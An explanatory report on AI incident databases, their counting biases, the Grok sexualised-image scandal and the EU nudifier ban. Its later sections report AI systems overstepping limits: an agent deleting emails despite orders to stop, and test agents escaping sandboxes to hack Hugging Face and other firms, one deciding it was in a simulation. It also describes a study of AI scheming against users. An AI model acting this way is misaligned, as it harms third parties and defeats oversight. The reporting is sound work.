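The AI Incident Database (AIID) dates from late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, McGregor (2026), recalls that companies were repeating one another's mistakes because nobody kept a shared record of them. Contributors submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors decide which incident each one describes. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions and listed 1,460 incidents by mid-2026. Of those submissions, 84 per cent came from 123 named contributors, most of whom submitted articles they happened to come across.

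AI Incident Database editors count as an incident any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. They do not need proof of the harm first. "Near harm" includes events such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). The editors separately list, as "issues", dangers that have not yet led to any event.

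The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) with much less human labour. A media-monitoring service scans 150,000 news sources and groups articles about the same event. Language models then label each group as an incident (an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm), a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or unrelated. By mid-2026 AIM contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that the entries may contain errors and omissions.

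AIM groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so it can count reports of a death, a later lawsuit and a verdict as three incidents. Its models also let through general articles about a type of harm rather than a particular event. AIM is a better guide to what the press is covering than to the number of incidents. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* uses it that way, sorting the reports into 14 themes and tracking how attention shifts among them.

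AIAAIC stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies", so its scope includes disputes in which nobody was harmed and software that few people would call AI. Its editors select entries by hand and often date them only to the month or year. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM in September 2026 and found 2,872 distinct incidents in the AIID and AIAAIC together. More than a thousand of these were probably in AIAAIC but not in the AIID.

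The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID) and does not look for other events, so it cannot cover more incidents than the AIID. The AIID's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* probably describes its method. A language model summarises each entry, identifies the kinds of harm and assigns a type of risk, then rates how severe each harm was. Researchers can rerun the model on the whole database whenever they change the categories, which would be expensive with human coders. But the model rates severity from press reports, which may not include how badly anyone was hurt.

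Editors struggle most with harm that does not come in separate events. Dutch officials wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and authorities took many of their children into foster care. Paeth and colleagues describe the tension between listing this as one incident and listing one per family. Nobody knows exactly when the algorithm entered the process or when the harm ended. Crashes of the same car model pose a related problem, because investigators often report them as a group, without the details editors need to separate them.

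### From a chatbot's message to a database entry

In November 2024 a 29-year-old graduate student was using Google's Gemini chatbot for coursework on the problems of ageing adults when it generated a message calling him "a burden on society" and asking him to die. He told CBS News that the message scared him for more than a day.

The AIID's editors recorded this as a single entry, number 845, dated 13 November 2024. The entry later became one of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues assembled from the three databases. To avoid counting an event twice, they first merged records that cited the same article. They then compared records that had similar wording and were dated within 45 days of each other, using a language model to decide whether they described the same event. The model had to keep records separate in uncertain cases, because a wrong merger erases an incident and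 so does more damage than a missed duplicate.

Another language model then read the record and the articles behind it and labelled the event, with a supporting quotation for each label. It classified the harm as psychological, the victim as an individual and the type of risk as exposure to toxic content. It listed Google as the system's provider but listed no deployer, because the student was using the chatbot privately. On 100 incidents, this model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

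The last step was to look for the harm in the financial filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In its annual report of January 2024, Alphabet had already warned investors that AI might bring risks related to "harmful content". Its February 2025 report kept that phrase, added violations of publicity rights and did not mention the student.

Surgeons could generalise from mine injuries because they kept treating the same kind of wound. The Gemini entry doesn't show how often the chatbot writes messages like the one it records, and only Google could find out.

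### The six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass to enter a database. The student's message passed all of them. The researchers' hypothetical example of a harm that would probably fail is a credit-scoring model that penalises people who live in certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language. The table shows how each filter applies to both cases.

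| Filter | Gemini's message | Credit-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the harm is noticeable | The student read it on his screen | Applicants see a refusal but not the pattern |
| Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure | The chatbot wrote the message | Applicants may not know that software scored them |
| Recording: someone makes a record, and it survives | Reporters could quote the chatbot's words | The lender replaces the model, and nobody documents the pattern |
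| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | He spoke to the press | No applicant can afford a court case |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | American media covered it | There is no article to find |
| Scope: the report fits the database's definition | One event harmed one person | A slow pattern may not look like an event |

Suppose that one kind of harm passes each filter 95 per cent of the time, counting only the cases that passed the filters before it, and that another kind passes each filter 60 per cent of the time. The shares that reach the database are:

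0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

0.60⁶ ≈ 0.05

If the two harms were equally common, the first would appear about 16 times as often as the second. These percentages are invented, because nobody has measured the filters, but they illustrate how moderate differences at each step can multiply into a large one. A ranking of AI harms by number of entries may therefore mostly reflect how visible each harm is.

If a reporting law raised the second harm's chance of disclosure from 60 to 95 per cent, the share recorded would rise only from 4.7 to 7.4 per cent. The law would do much more if it also made companies look for the harm and keep records of it.

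Incidents also take time to pass the filters. Where both dates were known, Allmendinger and colleagues found a median of 117 days between the start of the harm and the date of the record. In a quarter of these cases, the gap exceeded 485 days.

### What companies disclose

Companies have the most control over the disclosure filter, and American securities law offers a way to test how they use it. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Of the 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, 2,230 involved a registered company. Allmendinger and colleagues could study the 1,901 for which the company had filed reports both before and after the event. They sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk and checked whether the company had mentioned the type of harm that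 occurred.

| When the company's filings mentioned the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after it | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before it | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 per cent. Their filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but in 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

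The test was lenient enough to count Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" as a warning about a chatbot that made things up. But a company that left out a harm did not necessarily break the law, because a harm to the public may cost shareholders nothing. The study also had to exclude private companies, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

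Companies have been warning investors about more types of AI risk. The share of incidents whose type they never mentioned fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But their own incidents seem to have had little to do with this change. When a company began to mention a type of risk, it had been involved in an incident of that type during the previous year in only 6 per cent of cases. Most companies added their warnings at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT.

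McGregor blames the risk of lawsuits. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand that account to the victim's lawyers. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar suits were pending. McGregor has been asking companies for incident records for eight years, so he has a stake in the question, but the incentive he describes is plain. The Red Cross surgeons who published their records of mine injuries did not have that incentive, because they had not made the mines.

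### How merging changes a total

Mengesha and colleagues searched the databases for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged an American user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or had failed to discourage them. AIM returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, with four people harmed.

Their search of the AIID had the opposite problem. It found 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Two described whole groups, and one of these drew on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. In a chart of entries per year, that entry would count the same as one about a single death.

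These problems matter for studies that rely mainly on AIM. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving people under 18, of which 1,143 came from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They included an event if AI was materially involved, a child had plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it, and the report had enough detail to classify. They removed duplicates, and two researchers coded the incidents independently and settled their differences by discussion. In one case, software at a school near Baltimore misidentified a bag of crisps as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The coders recorded this as a loss of rights and freedoms because the student was not physically injured.

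Jiao and colleagues found that harm to children was mostly psychological or concerned their dignity and how others portrayed them. It occurred more often alongside misuse, poor oversight or an unsuitable setting than alongside defects in the model itself. They conclude that testing models before release cannot catch the kinds of harm that the press documents most often. A few clear cases, such as the school incident, would be enough to support that conclusion. The proportions are less certain, because reporters can see a bully or a careless school more easily than a flaw inside a model. The coders' agreement on what had gone wrong was also only 0.67, below the 0.80 that researchers usually want for firm conclusions, and Jiao and colleagues call those findings provisional.

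### Searching beyond the news

Researchers can avoid relying on journalists' choices by searching for evidence that users post themselves. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for AI systems that had deceived their users or acted against their instructions. They called the most serious form "scheming", meaning secretly pursuing goals that the system's developers or users do not share. They searched X for posts between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 that mentioned an AI system, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation.

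The search returned 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded 94.6 per cent of them, and a stronger one scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot that was more likely to show misconduct than a mundane error. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event, which left 698 incidents. In one, an AI agent deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails despite repeated orders to stop. The AI Incident Database (AIID) had recorded only a small fraction of the 698.

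Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, meaning the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor or the source raised some doubt. One scored 8 and none scored 9. Users can forge screenshots, although the researchers consider links to shared conversations safe from forgery. An agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that they often could not tell misunderstanding from misconduct.

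The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold. This suggests that the increase was not simply due to people talking more about misbehaving AI. But companies released several new agents during those months, and nobody outside the companies knew how many tasks people had given them. If use rose fivefold, the agents may have misbehaved no more often per task in March than in October.

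### Incidents and usage

The usual remedy is a rate, like road deaths per kilometre driven. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, tried to construct something similar for the most advanced AI systems, in a report led by an AI insurance company. They averaged four measures of trouble: AIID entries, lawsuits, and reports and enforcement figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic. They also averaged five measures of use, including the number of ChatGPT users and what businesses spent on access to models. They set both averages to 1 in 2023. By 2025 the average for trouble had reached 3.77 and the one for use 19.26:

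3.77 / 19.26 ≈ 0.20

On these figures, incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent in two years. Removing any one measure left the 2025 ratio between 11 and 31 per cent of its 2023 level.

The filters could produce much of this fall without any improvement in safety. On its own, the AIID's count of incidents with generative AI roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025 while business spending on models grew 25-fold, so the ratio fell to 8.7 per cent. Suppose that harm had grown exactly as fast as spending, and that each filter's pass rate had dropped from 60 to 40 per cent because chatbot failures were no longer news. The ratio would then have fallen to:

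(0.40 / 0.60)⁶ ≈ 0.088

Such a large drop at every filter is unlikely in only two years, so some of the improvement is probably real. The authors suspect that growing under-reporting outweighs the effect of growing press attention, and they call their result descriptive. They also warn that the worst incidents seem to be getting more severe, which a ratio of counts would not show.

The comparison least dependent on the press suggests a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth. This measure is still flawed, because a company that looks harder for abuse finds more of it, and its figures include harm that it prevented.

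Mengesha and colleagues take a narrower approach, in which the analyst first writes a question specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, what counts as harm and over what period, and then estimates harm and exposure separately. For a question about chatbots and self-harm, they started from OpenAI's statement that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied that share to all chatbot users in the United States.

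| Estimate for US users | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

The total number of bad responses rose by about two thirds while the risk in each conversation nearly halved. The paper's model allowed for large errors and gave this pattern a probability of only 59 per cent. The improvement is also based on OpenAI's tests of its own models, and the paper assumes that the results hold for every other company's chatbots.

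In AIM, the researchers found four people harmed in 2025, but their estimate for the same question was four million conversations. Most of those conversations probably did not lead to physical injury, and no news report could have included them.

### Nine points of comparison

The table sets the practice of casualty recorders, mainly Landmine Monitor and the UN human rights office (OHCHR), beside that of the AI databases.

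| | Casualty recording | AI incident databases |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | A person killed or injured | An event, which may harm one person, thousands or nobody |
| Case definition | Narrow, with stated exclusions | Broad, and different in each database |
| Search | Researchers ask hospitals, clearance teams and governments for records | Software scans the news, or contributors send in what they read |
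| Grading of sources | Recorders distinguish eyewitnesses from second-hand accounts | The AIID accepts an allegation |
| Severity | Killed or injured | Anything from a fright to a death |
| Denominator | Population, from a census or survey | Amount of use, which companies seldom publish |
| Victims' own accounts | Interviews and household surveys | Quotations in the press |
| Correction | Recorders revise totals when late records arrive | AIID editors can add reports to an entry, while late articles may create new entries in AIM |
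| Independence | Campaigners, charities and the UN | A non-profit group and a body of governments, with companies holding the usage data |

The first row causes the most confusion. A casualty total can mislead readers about who died or what killed them, but every unit in it is a person. A count of AI incidents has no such fixed meaning, so adding up the entries in a database doesn't show how many people AI has harmed.

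Late records add people to Landmine Monitor's totals, as they did for Myanmar in 2025. AIM's total may rise when an old AI case returns to the news, even though nobody else has been harmed.

Casualty recorders and AI databases are most alike in their limited independence. Landmine Monitor belongs to a campaign against the weapon whose victims it counts. In AI, a few people both keep the records and assess them. McGregor founded the AIID and co-wrote the paper on the six filters, the editors' paper and the insurance report. These people know the material well and write openly about its faults, but the field needs more reviewers who have no part in keeping the records.

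### Practices that would transfer

Written case definitions are the easiest casualty-recording practice for AI databases to adopt, and the better AI studies already have them. Allmendinger and colleagues published their full coding instructions, including rules for borderline cases. A false image of a politician counts as disinformation if a campaign produced it and as misleading content if its source is unknown. Databases could also follow casualty recorders' rule that a group must announce any change of method. In November 2024 the OECD changed how AIM identifies incidents, so anyone who compares counts from before and after that month should check whether the older entries follow the new method.

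AI incident databases could also adopt casualty recorders' grading of sources. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' 0-to-9 scale resembles OHCHR's practice of weighing how a source knows what happened and whether a simpler explanation would fit. A database could mark each entry as alleged, corroborated or established by a court or regulator. It should also count 50 articles that repeat one agency's story as one source, as OHCHR does.

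AI databases could present their totals as minimums, as Landmine Monitor does when it writes "at least". Mengesha and colleagues use entries as a lower bound on harm and consider this reasonable even for a database with duplicates, because so much harm goes unreported. They are probably right about most harms. But if opponents find that 77 entries describe only three events, they will have an easy reason to dismiss the rest. A published minimum should therefore include only cases that researchers have checked individually.

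Surveys would probably add the most. Doctors who went from house to house in Mozambique found several times as many mine casualties as hospital data had suggested. Pollsters already ask people about AI, but mostly about how they use it. A December 2025 survey found that 32 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for health information, twice the share of a year before. Pollsters could also ask these users whether they had followed the advice and come to harm, which would give both the number of cases and the population they came from. Surveys would still miss some cases, because some respondents would not know that an AI system was involved and others might not realise that its advice had been wrong.

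### Harms that do not fit on a list

Casualty recording works because an explosion happens in one place at one time, and everyone there knows what caused the injuries. Many AI harms have no such clear time, place or cause. When someone dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, the family, the company and the court may disagree about what part the chatbot played. A recommendation system that makes millions of people slightly worse informed may have no identifiable victim. When harm occurs in a private conversation, the victim may be the only person who knows about it.

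For diffuse or private harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys of how common they are and data from the companies that run the systems. These harms resemble nuclear fallout more than landmines, because nobody could list the individuals whom fallout had harmed. The scientists in St Louis instead measured how much strontium had reached children. Similarly, outside researchers could check a random sample of chatbot conversations for dangerous advice, with the users' consent and their names removed. Companies would have to provide the sample, but outsiders would no longer depend on the companies' own tests.

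Capture–recapture estimates the number of missing cases from the overlap between independent lists. It seems to take less work for AI incidents because several databases already exist, but the AIID and AIM probably draw on largely the same sources, as Mengesha and colleagues point out.

Suppose that an AI system harms 1,000 people in separate events, and that the press covers 100 of them. Two databases each pick up 60 of those 100 cases, chosen independently of each other, so 36 cases appear in both. The usual calculation gives:

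60 × 60 / 36 = 100

The estimate then equals the number of cases in the news and leaves out the 900 that no journalist covered. It would look reassuring, because the two databases together would contain 84 of the estimated 100 cases. Duplicates and split entries in AIM could instead raise the estimate by hiding some of the overlap. The two errors could also cancel out, so a plausible total would not be evidence that the method works.

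The method could work if one of the lists came from somewhere other than the press. Hospitals, poison centres and consumer complaint offices already keep records of injuries or losses. Their staff would have to start asking whether an AI system had played a part, and collect enough detail to match each case with a database entry without exposing the person's identity.

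## Sexual deepfakes: rapid counts and the EU ban on "nudification" apps

In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, was turning photographs of real people into sexualised images and posting them publicly. Researchers could therefore count this harm without help from hospitals or complaint offices, and they estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images in 11 days. By July the European Union had banned AI systems that make realistic nude or sexual images of people without their consent, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

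### What the tools do, and what people knew before 2026

A nudification tool, or nudifier, turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude by keeping the real face and inventing the body. According to Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, users need only sign up with an email address and upload a portrait, and the first few pictures are free. Many sites can also produce an explicit video from a menu of sex acts and poses, according to Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*.

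In September 2023 families in Almendralejo, a town in south-western Spain, discovered that local teenagers had made and shared fake nudes of more than 20 girls. That autumn the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child abuse images, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single dark-web forum. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 illegal in Britain. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues published a survey in 2024 of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2 per cent said they had been victims of fake sexual images.

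Victims also struggled to get the images removed. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers reported sexual images on X as non-consensual, and X removed none of them within three weeks. When the researchers made copyright complaints instead, X removed the images quickly. None of this evidence led to an EU ban on the tools.

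### Eleven days on X

Fontana and colleagues describe four steps in the older way of making these images, in which the user had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, generate the fake in private and then publish it somewhere else. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature that reduced this to one reply. A user could reply to someone's photograph with "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture in the same thread.

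Several groups began counting within days. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) came out on 5 January. Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour count by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. The New York Times (2026) used one AI model to find images of women and another to pick out the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. The best-known figure is from *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published on 22 January.

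| Count | Images examined | What counted | Result | Images per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% of images | Not estimated |
| Oh, in Bloomberg | One day of Grok's posts | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" | About 6,700 an hour | About 110 |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | Sexual images of women | At least 1.8 million in nine days | At least 140 |
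| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 3.0 million in 11 days | 190 |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew its sample from about 4.62 million images that Grok had posted. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and it found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. It then scaled up:

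(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

(101 / 20,000) × 4.62 million ≈ 23,000

Sampling error is small. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.97 to 3.03 million for all sexualised images, and from about 19,000 to 28,000 for those of children. Classification errors could matter more. If the classifier labelled five too many images in every hundred as sexualised, the total would be about 230,000 too high.

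The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised and did not assess consent, as Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes. Some of the pictures may show invented people, or users who had asked for pictures of themselves. The three million is therefore a count of images, and nobody knows how many people they depicted against their will. The AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), nevertheless describes all three million as non-consensual.

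### A record that the platform controls

Fontana and colleagues later made a stricter count. Between 19 February and 27 March they used ten accounts to collect two million of Grok's public conversations at random times, and could examine 50,041 in which it had generated an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 per cent of the 50,041. Excluding 57 cases in which users seemed to want pictures of themselves lowers the share to 2.94 per cent. About four in five targets appeared to be women, and nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases.

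The January and March counts used different criteria, so the difference between 65 per cent and 3 per cent doesn't show how well X's new restrictions worked. The January count included any sexualised picture, whereas the March count required an explicit request about a real person. It was also hard to make consistently. Three people who labelled the same 200 conversations agreed well but not perfectly (kappa of about 0.73), partly because they disagreed about what counted as intimate.

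Researchers could do this work only because Grok's replies were public. Images that people made in Grok's separate app never entered the public record. X could also limit researchers' access, and Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says the company blocked research on sexualised images by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch. Researchers also faced personal risks. Klasfeld (2026), in *Saturday Rewind*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate had already faced a lawsuit, and that the US Secretary of State had sanctioned its head, Imran Ahmed, over an earlier study of hate speech on X.

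### How the company responded

On 3 January Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" posted by Grok's account. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people on 14 January, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. X also banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes. But Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate app could still undress people, and that 29 per cent of the sampled images of children were still online on 15 January.

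These measures came before the three-million estimate, so the estimate cannot have caused them. The earlier counts may have helped, but public anger also did, and it had begun before anyone published a number. Several countries, including Indonesia and Malaysia, had also blocked Grok by then.

In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X continues to host CSAM content*. In November Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* on lawsuits by people who alleged that Grok had made naked images from their childhood photographs. Musk had promised in January that users who made illegal material would face consequences. American police have arrested several such users, and xAI, which makes Grok, has sued one, according to Masnick and Bode on the blog Techdirt.

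### From outrage to law

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill amending the EU's AI Act, on 19 November 2025, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). Koever traces the ban to members of the European Parliament. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* describes their March negotiating position, which included the ban. They reached a deal with the member states on 7 May. Parliament approved the text in June and the Council, which represents the governments, on 29 June. The law came into force on 27 July, and companies had until 2 December to comply with the ban.

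Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) linked the May deal to the outrage over Grok. The timing supports that link, but the explanation in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not mention Grok or any of the counts. It refers only to "widespread use" of the tools and "abuse at scale". Michael McNamara, who helped steer the bill through Parliament, also gave no numbers when he said in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release in June that the apps "impact real people, overwhelmingly women". The counts probably helped by making it hard to dismiss the images as a few lapses, but the images alone might have been enough.

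### Why it moved fast

The girls in Almendralejo were identifiable in 2023, yet EU negotiators agreed on the original AI Act that December without banning the tool their schoolmates had used. Identifiable victims therefore don't explain the speed of the later ban. In January 2026, by contrast, the images were public. Victims found them under their own posts on X, and researchers could sample them. On an ordinary nudifier site, only the operator and the customer see the result, so outsiders can count visits but not pictures.

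Existing law on child abuse material made the images harder to defend. Images that appeared to show children made up only half a per cent of the sample, but no company could argue that they were acceptable, and lawmakers did not have to prove that they were harmful. Nudifiers also had few respectable users and no real equivalent of the military utility that kept some states out of the weapons treaties. Companies that make general image generators had more to lose, and the law accommodates them by requiring safeguards rather than banning the underlying technical ability.

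The best explanation for the ban's speed is that lawmakers could add it to a bill already under negotiation. That bill's main purpose was to postpone duties on high-risk AI systems due to start on 2 August 2026, so negotiators had a deadline. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The EU also passes such laws by majority, so a single government could not block the ban as it could have in the CCW. However, the bill does not explain why lawmakers chose this harm, and without the scandal they might have passed the delay without a ban.

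### What the ban covers

The ban applies to companies that put a system on the market and to those that use one. It covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

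| Case | Does the ban on non-consensual images apply? |
|---|---|
| Website intended to undress people without their consent | Yes |
| General image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly makes such images and lacks adequate safeguards | Yes |
| General image generator with adequate safeguards | No, but the provider must correct misuse that comes to light |
| Realistic picture of a real person in an ordinary bikini | No |
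| Nude picture of an invented person | No |
| Cartoonish nude of a real person | No |

The bikini rule means that the ban leaves out many of the images that caused the scandal. Fontana and colleagues found requests to remove clothing or expose more skin in 42 per cent of their confirmed cases, and some of those involved only opening a shirt. X's January rule against putting real people in revealing clothes went further than the EU's law. The law is narrower because it restricts freedom of expression, and such restrictions have to be justified. The total of three million images is therefore the wrong measure of the harm that the EU banned, because it includes many images that the ban doesn't cover.

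The law also covers few individual users, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer, the party that uses a system, excludes people acting for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who makes a fake nude from a classmate's photograph is therefore mainly a matter for criminal law, while the AI Act targets the company that supplied the tool.

### Open models

Developers of open-weight models publish the model files, so anyone can download a model and remove its safeguards. AlgorithmWatch warned that holding developers responsible for every misuse would paralyse open research and strengthen the largest companies. The law partly reflects this concern. Its test for safeguards is whether users can get around them without significant technical changes, and it also takes account of how the developer released the model. Koever explains that someone who deliberately removes the safeguards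 becomes responsible for the modified system.

That division of responsibility is fair but hard to enforce against someone anonymous. This is already a practical problem. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the biggest nudifier sites send photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) had urged the EU in October to cover misuse of such models, along with "gateway" sites that link a named person's page to a nudifier. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found that 50 were affected, including about one in six of the women. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time, while 22 appeared on gateway pages.

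American and British law require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, whereas the EU has set no fixed deadline. But removal rules have limits. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums for making these images, which found that a new American law had not reduced activity there.

### The first days of enforcement

Mantzarlis reported that nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on 2 December. The ten had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Only one, governed by Estonian law, appeared to be offline, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Green members of the European Parliament, who had campaigned for the ban, commissioned research that found the same. One of them, Lena Schilling, who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to a speed limit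 without cameras.

The ban has applied for one day, too short a time to judge it, and countries are unevenly prepared to enforce it. National authorities share the work with the Commission's AI Office, which has powers over AI built into very large platforms such as X. Germany's regulator has more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, and Ireland's AI Office is five months old. Austria had not named an authority, according to Grüne (2026), a press release from the Austrian Greens. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta about how they keep such apps off their services. Guidelines on the ban are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

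Regulators will also find private sites harder to examine than Grok's public replies. Mantzarlis's team tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph. None rejected it for its content, and six showed a nude result for free. The test does not prove that the sites broke the law, because the law protects only real, identifiable people. Most sites ask users to tick a box confirming consent, and outsiders cannot see whether there are other safeguards. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photographs, or legally protecting tests that use real pictures donated for the purpose.

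## AI agent incidents of 2026 and the reporting rules that followed

In the best-known AI incidents of 2026, AI companies often took months to notice what had happened, even though they keep logs of what their own systems do during tests. These incidents involved agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks step by step. Companies test agents in sandboxes, closed-off computing environments meant to keep them away from real networks. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all said that agents left their test environments over the summer and broke into real organisations' systems.

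### Hugging Face, and the search that followed

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data shared by developers, announced on 16 July that an intruder had got into its systems, but did not say who it was. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its own agents had done it during a test, according to SAN's *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) also says the agents compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure.

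OpenAI had missed an earlier warning. In its technical report of 26 August, the company acknowledged that one of its teams saw the models communicating without authorisation in late May but did not escalate the matter. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, cited this in a letter asking Anthropic whether its staff had seen similar signs.

Anthropic began reviewing records of its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's confirmation. It checked 141,006 test runs and announced a week later that its Claude models had gained access to outside organisations' systems in three of them (PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). The earliest case happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In one case the model correctly wrote in its reasoning that its next step would be a real attack if the environment were real, but then concluded that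 it was still in a simulation.

Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. Few disclosures include the number of runs, so outsiders can rarely calculate a rate like this. But Casar asked which period, models and types of test the review covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones, which they were not. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents using an Anthropic model had targeted real people and organisations during a test. Casar (2026) noted in his first letter to the company that one agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. In October Anthropic disclosed more incidents, one of them from May.

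### The 19 cases OpenAI published

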